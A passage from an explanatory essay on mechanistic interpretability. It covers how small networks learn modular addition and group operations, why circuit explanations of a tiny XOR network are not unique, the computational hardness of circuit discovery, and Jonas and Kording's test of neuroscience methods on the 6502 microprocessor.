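A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens when *k* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of *n*, so the right answer gets the top score.

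Take *n* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1.

| Answer *k* | Score with *f* = 1 | Score with *f* = 2 | Total for *f* = 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only about 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, 0 and 2. The second frequency gives 0 and 2 low scores, which widens the gap to about 1.60. Adding *f* = 3 would widen it to 3.5.

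The extra frequencies matter even more for larger clocks. For *n* = 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of about 0.0015, which a tiny error elsewhere in the network could erase. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which together give a lead of about 2.4 if they all count equally.

Several checks supported the account. The scores in step 3, with one adjustable coefficient per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 units in the hidden layer, 433 closely followed a formula built from waves of a single frequency, and replacing those units' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. In ablation tests by Nanda and colleagues, removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs seriously worsened performance, whereas removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%.

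The explanation also helped explain grokking. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and how well it would do without them. The circle procedure had been developing since about the 1,400th pass, but accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about the 9,400th, as training removed the memorised answers. The training rule included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and the circle procedure needs smaller weights than memorising does. Barez and colleagues report that a later theory, in which the two solutions compete under weight decay, predicted two further effects, ungrokking and semi-grokking, which experiments then confirmed.

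This is more than an after-the-fact explanation, but it has limits. The measurements rely on the five frequencies of the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### From clocks to shuffles

Clock arithmetic is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another group. Unlike turns of a clock hand, two reorderings can give different results depending on which comes first.

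Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the circle account to every finite group. Mathematicians can represent each element *g* of a group by a matrix ρ(*g*), a square grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*)

For clock arithmetic, these matrices are rotations, and multiplying two of them adds their angles. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c* by adding up the diagonal entries of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*)⁻¹. This sum, called the trace, is largest when *c* is the right answer.

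Chughtai and colleagues tested the proposal most closely on a network that combines reorderings of five objects. A group usually has several families of such matrices, and two families explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 outputs. Removing the rest did not harm the network's performance. Networks trained on seven different groups fitted the same scheme, but the families they used depended on their random starting weights. The researchers concluded that studying one network is not enough to predict the details of another, even when both learn the same task.

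Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, then trained the same kind of network on the same task but concluded that it finds the answer by elimination and never multiplies matrices. They found that almost every unit sorts the reorderings into a few classes (called cosets) and treats all members of a class alike. Some units separate the reorderings that take an even number of swaps from those that take an odd number. Others test whether the combined reordering puts a particular object in a particular position. Such a unit adds one number that depends on the first reordering to another that depends on the second, and the two cancel if the object ends up in that position. If the unit is active, the network can rule out that placement. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and together they identify any of the 120 results.

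The two accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at a network's outputs. We can write a reordering of five objects as a 5 × 5 grid, with a 1 where an object lands in a position and a 0 everywhere else. This grid is a matrix of the kind Chughtai and colleagues describe, and its 25 entries are the placements in the elimination account. The trace counts how many objects the candidate answer puts in the right place. A network could reach that count by multiplying matrices or by eliminating placements.

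Chughtai and colleagues did also examine the hidden units. In the larger of the two clusters of units, the product ρ(*ab*) accounted for only about 11% of the variation, yet removing that part ruined the network's performance. The units therefore carry essential information about *ab*, but the result doesn't show how they obtain it. Stander and colleagues report that it took extensive effort to understand why the two teams had read the same data so differently. They conclude that even with such a simple task it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

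### The clock and the pizza

Researchers soon found that networks can also learn clock arithmetic by a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, a paper presented in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer on addition mod 59. Transformers have a step called attention, which combines information from different parts of the input in proportions that the network computes from the input itself. This lets the network multiply signals. The circle procedure, which Zhong and colleagues named the *clock*, needs this multiplication for its cosines and sines. In the second kind of transformer, they fixed the proportions in advance, so attention could no longer multiply. The network still learned to add, by a procedure they called the *pizza*.

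The pizza starts with the same two points on a circle but takes their average, which is the midpoint of the straight line between them. Seen from the centre, the midpoint of 3 and 5 on a seven-hour clock lies in the direction of 4. Doubling 4 gives 8, which is 1 on this clock. The drawback is that the strength of the signal depends on how far the midpoint is from the centre. For a circle of radius 1 this distance is

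|cos(π*f*(*a* − *b*)/*n*)|

It is 0.62 in the example and close to zero when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, where the network has to rely on its other frequencies. The clock does not have this weakness, so a dependence on *a* − *b* became a way to tell the two methods apart.

Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one procedure to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures. An explanation of one network therefore might not apply to another, even if both had learned from the same examples.

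### One procedure for all of them?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues argued that all these procedures are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The limit is 91 because 7 × 13 = 91.

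A prime such as 113 can't be split up in this way, so the approximate version uses sets of near neighbours instead of exact remainders. In the table above, only the answers 0, 1 and 2 score above zero with *f* = 1. With *f* = 2, only 1, 4 and 5 do, because doubling all the numbers puts 4 and 5 next to 1 on the circle. The only answer in both sets is 1.

This view also explains why a few frequencies are enough. If we pick frequencies at random, each one gives a particular wrong answer a high score only some of the time, and the chance that the same wrong answer scores highly on all of them shrinks exponentially with each extra frequency. There are *n* − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so the number of frequencies required grows roughly like log *n*. McCracken and colleagues estimate that log*ₑ* *n* frequencies give an even chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by about 15%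 of the maximum score. For *n* = 113 that is 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five. The derivation is rough because it assumes random frequencies of equal strength and uses an approximation that McCracken and colleagues acknowledge is sometimes quite bad.

McCracken and colleagues ran much broader experiments than earlier ones. They trained plain feed-forward networks and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. They counted the frequencies the networks used as *n* varied from 3 to 4,999 in the feed-forward networks and up to 4,013 in the transformers, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve in *n*. When *n* was 66, the networks more often used frequencies that share a factor with 66, where exact remainders are available.

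The analysis assumes that each unit's input is the sum of a sine wave in *a* and a sine wave in *b*, both of the same frequency. To test this, McCracken and colleagues replaced the units with fitted waves. In feed-forward networks with up to four layers, this usually left accuracy at 100%. In transformers, the assumption held well for the first layer, but fitting many units in later layers also required a wave in *a* + *b*. In narrower networks, some units also contained a second frequency. The fit improved with width in tests of up to 16,384 units, so the evidence is strongest for networks much wider than the task requires.

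The logarithmic count also has exceptions. Feed-forward networks with a single hidden layer and no learned step for encoding the inputs use about *n*/2 frequencies, which is all of them. Adding a layer or an encoding step reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained with a modified learning rule rely on more frequencies than usual. About log *n* frequencies are enough for the task, but the number a network learns also depends on its design and training.

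### What the unification settles

McCracken and colleagues deliberately define the common procedure loosely. A network uses about log *n* frequencies, each with a set of units that pick out different neighbourhoods containing the right answer. Any unit that follows a single wave fits this description, because a wave is positive over a run of neighbours and negative over the rest. They acknowledge that every sinusoidal unit satisfies the theorem they rely on. Most of the evidence for the unification therefore shows only that units follow single waves. This is a real discovery, and together with the argument about wrong answers it correctly predicted how the number of frequencies would grow. But it fits both the clock and the pizza, so we can't use it to determine which of them a network uses.

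The unification therefore mostly answers a different question. Zhong and colleagues had asked which steps a network goes through, and McCracken and colleagues describe what those steps have in common. A researcher can use the common description to predict how many frequencies a new network will learn, but needs to know about the pizza algorithm to tell which pairs of inputs give the weakest signals.

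In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one as a clock and the other as a pizza. They measured the totals that enter the units before negative values become zero. In both networks, the totals for units of the same frequency formed the same flat disc, which is what the pizza's averaging produces. Both networks also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, which was supposed to identify a pizza. The two designs remained almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

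If they are right, the original account was right about the first step, points on circles, and the last, cosine scores, but wrong about what happens between them. Nanda and colleagues' measurements would still be valid, because the team found waves in *a* + *b* after the units had set negative values to zero. The new result covers only *n* = 59, and its two lead authors also led the unification paper, so an independent check would be valuable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), from Stanford, reports the unification without disputing it and describes a clock in networks that learn modular multiplication.

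McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and colleagues on permutations. They treat the classes of reorderings as an exact case of their approximate neighbourhoods, and conjecture that networks use something similar for every group. They also dispute the claim that networks look up matrices, because some of the weights that encode the inputs were larger than 2, and no entry in a rotation matrix is larger than 1. They tested only clock arithmetic and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations, so the conjecture remains untested for the groups in between.

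None of these accounts explains why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition. It tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training examples instead of assuming them.

### From explanation to proof

A stricter test of these explanations is whether they can guarantee a network's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues' network has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so running it on every pair proves its exact accuracy. A *compact proof* guarantees a minimum accuracy with less computation than that, so it has to exploit some structure in the weights. ARC's test also limits computation, but it requires an estimate rather than a guarantee.

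The 2023 account was too incomplete for a compact proof. It left 79 of the 512 units without a close single-frequency formula and 5% of the variation in the outputs unexplained. Ablation suggested that these leftovers do no harm, but Nanda and colleagues learned this by running the network on the pairs, which a compact proof is meant to avoid. The proof would have to show from the weights that the leftovers can never make a wrong answer score higher than the right one.

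Waves in *a* + *b* seem to require multiplication, but the units only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. McCracken and colleagues note that neither Nanda and colleagues nor Chughtai and colleagues had explained how the units produce these waves.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues took up this part of the problem in 2024 in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, which describes the layer as computing a numerical integration. Numerical integration finds the area under a curve by adding up thin slices. We can see how this would work using the single-wave units described above. Let *w* = 2π*f*/*n*, and let each unit have its own shift φ. The total entering a unit is

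cos(*wa* − φ) + cos(*wb* − φ) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 − φ)

The unit replaces negative totals with zero and passes the result on to each answer *k* with the weight cos(*wk* − 2φ). Each unit contributes one slice. If there are many units and their shifts are spread evenly around the circle, the slices add up to almost exactly a constant times

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*k* − *a* − *b*))

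The first factor is the pizza's dependence on the distance between the inputs, and the second is the score from the worked example. The layer multiplies by adding the outputs of many units, although no single unit multiplies.

This is useful for proofs because the error in the sum depends on the number of slices and how evenly the shifts are spread. Someone could calculate a limit on that error from the weights, once for each frequency, instead of checking thousands of pairs. Also in 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues sought a verified account of networks that learn groups such as permutations (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*).

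Researchers still don't know how many units a network needs for each frequency. McCracken and colleagues could prove only that it needs at least one, and their experiments gave them no obvious way to improve on that result. They think researchers must answer this question before claiming to fully understand how networks do clock arithmetic.

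## A tiny logic network with many correct explanations

The dispute over the clock and the pizza concerned networks that might really have worked differently. Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined single networks with fixed weights, small enough to list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false answer. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

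The network has only four possible inputs, so researchers can fully check any claim about its behaviour. Many different explanations still passed these checks, so the network lacks identifiability, meaning that the checks do not narrow the explanations down to one.

### Two ways to search

Some researchers who want a mechanistic explanation start with the network's parts. They pick a circuit *C*, silence everything else, and see how often the answer changes:

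circuit error = (inputs where *C* and the whole network disagree) / (all inputs tested)

A circuit with zero error still needs an interpretation. For XOR this means giving each unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a rule for reading its activation as true or false (for example, "true if above ½"). The mapping is consistent if, for every unit and every input,

reading of the unit = gate applied to the readings of the units that feed it

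Other researchers start with a procedure and look for its intermediate results among the activations. Their main test is the *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with the ones it had on another input, and let it finish. They make the same replacement in the proposed procedure, and check whether the two answers match. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

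IIA = (swaps after which the network and the procedure agree) / (all swaps tried)

This is a harder test than matching ordinary outputs, because the swaps create situations that no input produces. A procedure in which the network combines two intermediate results has to predict what happens when those results come from different inputs.

### Two recipes in the same three units

XOR has several familiar recipes. Two of them are:

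1. (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)
2. (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

The first recipe checks that at least one input is true and then rules out the case where both are. The second checks whether *a* alone or *b* alone is true. They give the same output for all four input combinations but have different intermediate results.

A hand-built network of the same shape as the trained one shows how both can fit. Its weights are chosen for illustration, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

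*h*₁ = max(0, *a*)  *h*₂ = max(0, *b*)  *h*₃ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

*h*₄ = max(0, *h*₁ − *h*₃)  *h*₅ = max(0, *h*₂ − *h*₃)  *h*₆ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃)

The network answers "true" if *h*₄ + *h*₅ + *h*₆ is more than ½.

| *a*, *b* | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ | *h*₄, *h*₅, *h*₆ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | false |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | true |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | true |
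| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | false |

There are eight ways to choose which units of the second hidden layer to keep, and five of them give a circuit with zero error. Unit 6 is enough by itself. Units 4 and 5 together are also enough, so two perfect circuits can have no unit of that layer in common.

Suppose we keep only unit 6. Its total is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃, and we can put the brackets in two places:

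(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − 2*h*₃ = (*h*₁ − *h*₃) + (*h*₂ − *h*₃)

The left side shows the first recipe, with OR in units 1 and 2 and AND in unit 3. The right side shows the second, with "*a* alone" in the difference between units 1 and 3 and "*b* alone" in the difference between units 2 and 3.

Both recipes also correctly predict the network's output after swaps. For example, suppose the input is (1, 1) and the replacement comes from (1, 0). For the first recipe, we replace the result of AND, so *h*₃ changes from 1 to 0. Unit 6 then has an activation of 2 and the network outputs "true", as the recipe predicts when OR is true and AND is false. For the second recipe, we replace "*a* alone" by raising *h*₁ to 2, which changes the difference *h*₁ − *h*₃ from 0 to 1. Unit 6 then has an activation of 1, and the network again outputs "true", as predicted. Across all 16 pairs of inputs for each intermediate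 result, both recipes have an IIA of 100%.

In the trained XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Starting from procedures didn't produce a unique explanation either, because several procedures fitted the network and a single procedure could fit it in several places. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises these experiments as showing that the number of valid explanations grows dramatically with the size of the network.

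Such totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. If we read an activation of 0 as "true" for unit 3, AND becomes NOT-AND, and the rest of the recipe changes to match. We learn nothing new about the network from this relabelling. But the two recipes above differ by more than a relabelling, since no relabelling turns "at least one is true" into "*a* alone".

### What exactly is unknown?

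Someone could argue that we don't know what the network computes, because we would have to know its intermediate steps. On this argument, our only evidence for the first recipe is that it passes the tests. The second recipe passes the same tests but describes different steps, so we have no reason to believe one rather than the other.

The conclusion is too strong, because we know that the network computes XOR and we know every weight. If anything is unknown, it is the procedure, Marr's middle level. It isn't clear that the hand-built network follows one particular procedure, because unit 6 adds three numbers and nothing in it groups them one way rather than the other.

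The argument is much stronger when the competing explanations make different predictions, as the clock and the pizza do, because choosing the wrong one then leads to mistakes about the network's behaviour. Non-uniqueness matters most when explanations fit everything tested so far but disagree about something not yet tested.

### Any procedure in any network

Whether a recipe that fits a network with 100% IIA reveals anything about it depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into intermediate results. The second recipe needed a mild translation, using differences between units instead of the units themselves. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when researchers allow any reversible translation, however complicated.

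They proved that every procedure for a task then fits every network that performs it, under a few conditions they consider reasonable. The most important condition is that different inputs leave each layer in different states, so no information about the input is lost. A complicated enough translation can therefore treat each state as a label for its input and map it to whatever intermediate result the procedure requires. After a swap, it can map the new result to a state from which the rest of the network will produce the required answer. The other conditions ensure that such states exist and that the procedure's steps fit into the network's layers.

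The proof shows only that a perfect translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one from examples. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed procedure picks the right name based on the order in which the names appear. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

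Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet the procedure could be fitted to models of every size, and the fit was perfect even in untrained models, whose weights were still random. In those models, the translation must be performing the computation rather than the model itself.

Simpler translations were more informative. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, which add up activations with fixed weights, the fit in the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect only after training, and it improved roughly as the model's performance did. With more complicated translations, the fit became perfect earlier in training, and with the most complicated ones it was nearly perfect throughout. The number of procedures that fit a network therefore depends on both its training and the translations the researcher allows.

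The same pattern appeared in a small network that compares two pairs of objects and reports whether the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. With linear translations, the intermediate comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With more complicated translations, this difference disappeared, so a researcher who used only linear ones could have drawn a conclusion about the layers that the more complicated ones would not support.

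Even with the complicated translations, a procedure that copies the first object and does everything else in one step scored only about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translations were still too small, since the information seemed to be present. A theorem that a suitable translation exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it with a limited number of examples.

The theorem would not apply if researchers used only linear translations, but there is evidence that some networks store information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers who use only linear translations may miss what a network does, while allowing any translation lets them find whatever explanation they look for. Sutter's group knows of no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes. A linear restriction also would not rule out either of the two XOR recipes,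 because both need only linear translations.

### Prediction and control

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, a procedure is a simplified version of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that a network implements every procedure that fits in this way, even under a contrived translation, because people can learn from the fit how to control the network. But they deny that every such fit is a good explanation.

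Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems trivially carry out computations. Many philosophers replied that a real implementation must also get cause and effect right. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger form of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the contrived translations also get cause and effect right.

Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits for the task with two pairs. The first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. The second checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four objects, so no part of it is devoted to the second pair. A suitable translation still recovers the missing check, because the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine the result for the second. Many people feel that the second circuit doesn't really use the first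 one's procedure. Geiger and colleagues think this feeling is about what makes a good explanation, and that a good explanation has to predict new cases.

Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed with a new pair of arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. A contrived translation that fits only the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues point to experiments on language models in which researchers used linear translations to find a procedure's intermediate results, which helped them predict how the models would handle new versions of a task. They add that such predictions require some knowledge of how the system learns, which causal abstraction leaves out.

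This seems right for most networks people care about, since nobody can test a chatbot on every sentence. But it can't help us choose between the two XOR recipes, because all four inputs have been tested and there is nothing new to predict. Geiger and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what more anyone could demand than this kind of fit when explaining a precisely defined behaviour of a particular system. By that standard, both recipes are as good as an explanation can be. Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility that explanations need only support prediction and control, so they may not need to be unique.

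### Stricter tests

People who want a single explanation can add requirements. In the hand-built network, the second recipe passed one of its tests only because we raised unit 1 to an activation of 2, which it never has on a real input. A rule against such values would reject that version of the recipe and keep the first recipe. But if we silence unit 6 and keep units 4 and 5, the second recipe satisfies the rule too. Unit 4 is then "*a* alone", unit 5 is "*b* alone", and every swap uses values that occur on real inputs. The rule therefore narrows the choice only for someone who has already chosen a circuit.

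Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help choose between the two recipes either, because they are about equally simple. In other cases, it can rule out contrived translations that are much longer than the procedure they support.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining evidence that a network uses the information found in it with evidence about what job each part does and how those jobs depend on one another. Changing a part and seeing a change in behaviour isn't enough, because several accounts of the part's job may predict the same change. Researchers should look for an intervention for which the accounts predict different results. To choose between the two XOR recipes, they would first have to find such an intervention.

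Hu and colleagues also suggest checking which findings hold when conditions change. In some language models, the procedure has stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the parts that carry it out have changed. In such cases, it may be a mistake to look for a unique explanation at the most detailed level of description.

### Do large models have the same problem?

Several papers from 2026 tested whether non-uniqueness occurs only in toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that it persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But circuits with different parts carried out the same function, which supports the view that many apparently rival explanations are compatible. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also found that several distinct circuits can support one task in a language model. Even an explanation with only three connections had no uniquely essential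 part.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the defensible choices an analyst makes when looking for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two findings needn't conflict, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs and kept the task the same. Together they suggest that researchers have to measure whether two circuits are equivalent, rather than assume it because both pass the usual test.

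The number of alternative explanations may also depend on the model's confidence in its answer. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternatives are common when confidence is low and less common when it is high. This is encouraging for anyone trying to explain a model's settled abilities, though alternatives may still exist.

Listing every candidate, as Méloux and colleagues did, was not possible in any of these papers. Six hidden units give only 64 possible subsets. The clock-arithmetic network that Nanda and colleagues studied has 512 units in its hidden layer, which give 2⁵¹² subsets, a number with 155 digits.

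A search through a large number of candidates can still be feasible if some method can skip most of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated whether such a method could exist for plain feed-forward networks. They proved, among other results, that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on one particular input. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

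The problem stays hard in shallow networks, and accepting a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't help in general. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable, so there is probably no generally fast way to get a total like the one Méloux and colleagues obtained. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data often turn out not to be.

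Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier problem, which is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit known to be essential, rather than one in which every unit is essential. It is easier because such a circuit can be found by silencing a network's units one by one. The whole network gives the right output and the empty one usually doesn't, so at some point silencing one more unit must break it. The circuit just before that point is the answer. Popular automated methods also remove parts one at a time, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that these methods are suited to finding this kind of circuit. Such a circuit may contain many units that do nothing useful, and removing the units in a different order can produce a different circuit.

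These are worst-case results. Adolfi and colleagues leave open the possibility that trained networks have special structure that makes their circuits easier to find, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They also show that some of the hard questions about particular inputs can be converted into a well-studied logic problem. Existing solvers for that problem often work well in practice despite the worst case, so researchers may be able to answer such questions for some networks of moderate size.

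## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Methods for explaining brains are hard to test because nobody has the right answer to compare their results with. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a computer chip that engineers fully understand. They chose the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version called the 6507, an early Atari games console.

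The idea came from an essay about cell biology, Lazebnik (2002), *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* Yuri Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves. Biologists were then publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the topic, but their understanding of it wasn't getting clearer. He imagined biologists trying to repair a radio with their usual methods. They would get many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them, and note which damaged part went with which fault. Lazebnik would judge their understanding by whether they could then fix a broken one. Jonas and Kording wanted a system that was as well understood as a radio but closer to a brain in complexity.

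### What the methods should have found

A transistor is a switch with three terminals, one of which controls whether current flows between the other two. A few transistors make a logic gate such as AND, a few gates make a circuit that adds two binary digits, and a row of those circuits adds whole numbers. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, stores the result in one of a few small internal memories called registers, and then fetches the next instruction. Most computer science students learn this account, so readers can easily judge how closely a method's results match it.

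A team of enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing of several of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they only started up and ran without a player.

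### No Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by seeing what an animal or patient can't do without it. Damage of this kind is called a lesion. Jonas and Kording made 3,510 lesions, each time forcing one transistor permanently on, and checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first frame. They report that 1,565 lesions had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These add up to 3,511, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

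A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons that were each necessary for only one behaviour might well conclude that they were specialised for it. This is wrong for the chip, because the game is a list of instructions stored in the cartridge. The chip is the same whichever cartridge someone plugs in, and MOS was selling it years before anyone wrote Donkey Kong.

A lesion can stop only one game even if the transistor it disables has the same job in all three. Suppose that transistor helps the adding circuit carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, and the lesion prevents that carry. The chip still adds 3 and 4 correctly, because that sum doesn't need the carry. But 9 + 8 comes out as 1 instead of 17, because the missing carry is worth 16. If Donkey Kong needs to add 9 and 8 before it draws its first frame, and the other games don't need that carry so early, the lesion stops only Donkey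 Kong.

The label also depends on which games are tested and for how long. If we added a fourth game that needed the carry, the transistor would no longer be unique to Donkey Kong. If Space Invaders needed the transistor one second after the first frame, a longer test would put it in a different group. The lesion shows that one game's opening instructions depend on this transistor and the others' don't, which is mostly a fact about the games.

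These lesions were much cleaner than lesions in brains, because each affected exactly one part and no other part could adapt to take over its function.

### Recording everything

The method that got closest to the chip's real organisation used its wiring. Jonas and Kording had earlier written an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections, and they applied it to the part of the chip around three registers. It found one group of transistors that stored digits, others that mostly turned 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and another that connected the registers to a shared data line. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so these "types" reflect positions in the circuit, and a list of them doesn't explain how the chip executes an instruction. The wiring was enough to simulate the chip only because engineers know exactly what a transistor does with its inputs. Biologists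 don't know this for most neurons, even in the roundworm, whose wiring they have mapped completely.

Jonas and Kording then analyzed the transistors' activity, counting each switch from off to on as a spike. Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some feature of the world, such as the brightness of a spot of light, and call the result a tuning curve. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. Jonas and Kording show five of them, and know from the chip's design that none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The brightness and the transistors' activity probably both changed as the game moved from one stage to another.

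This is a harsher test of tuning curves than many laboratory experiments are. A vision researcher can randomize what an animal sees, so that the stimulus doesn't change in step with everything else. Here the brightness was the chip's own output, and nobody controlled it. But tuning is easy to over-interpret in real neurons too. Mirror neurons in monkeys fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do the same, and some researchers concluded that these neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, object that no separate behavioural experiment showed that the monkey understood anything.

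The next analysis was of correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the group as a whole produced patterns that independent transistors would not. This can happen in very simple systems. If we flip two coins and switch on a light when exactly one lands heads, no two of the three are correlated, yet any two determine the third. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group patterns in neurons, and have hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip's statistics were remarkably similar, although its parts interact in a very simple way.

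Most recordings from human brains average over many cells, so Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within several small regions of the chip. The averages looked like brain signals. Different regions had different rhythms. Slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, in roughly the proportions that neuroscientists often take as a sign that a brain is balanced between order and disorder. The chip's rhythms are a by-product of its computation and reveal little about how information moves through it.

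They also used the regional averages to look for causes, with a statistic called *Granger causality*. It tests whether the past activity of regions X and Y together predicts Y's activity better than Y's past alone. The analysis correctly suggested that the circuits that decode instructions influence the registers, and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also found communication between two independent parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong, and missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall. Someone who didn't already know the chip's design could not have told which of these results were right.

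Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction, which summarises the activity of thousands of units as a mixture of a few patterns. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, which keeps its parts in step, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals are real and important, but the researchers could recognise them only because they already knew what signals to look for, and neither reveals what the chip is computing.

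The methods found real structure, but nothing in the results would lead a reader to the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions, even though the recordings were complete and free of noise. Krakauer and colleagues call this result "sobering". The finding still rests on the judgement of two people who already knew the answer, because they didn't score understanding numerically or give the data to anyone who had never heard of a microprocessor.

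### Is the comparison fair?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip differs from a brain in many ways. Neurons are noisy and far slower than transistors, many more of them work at once, and each typically has thousands of times as many inputs. The brain evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Brains also have more redundancy, so killing one neuron rarely matters as much as breaking one transistor.

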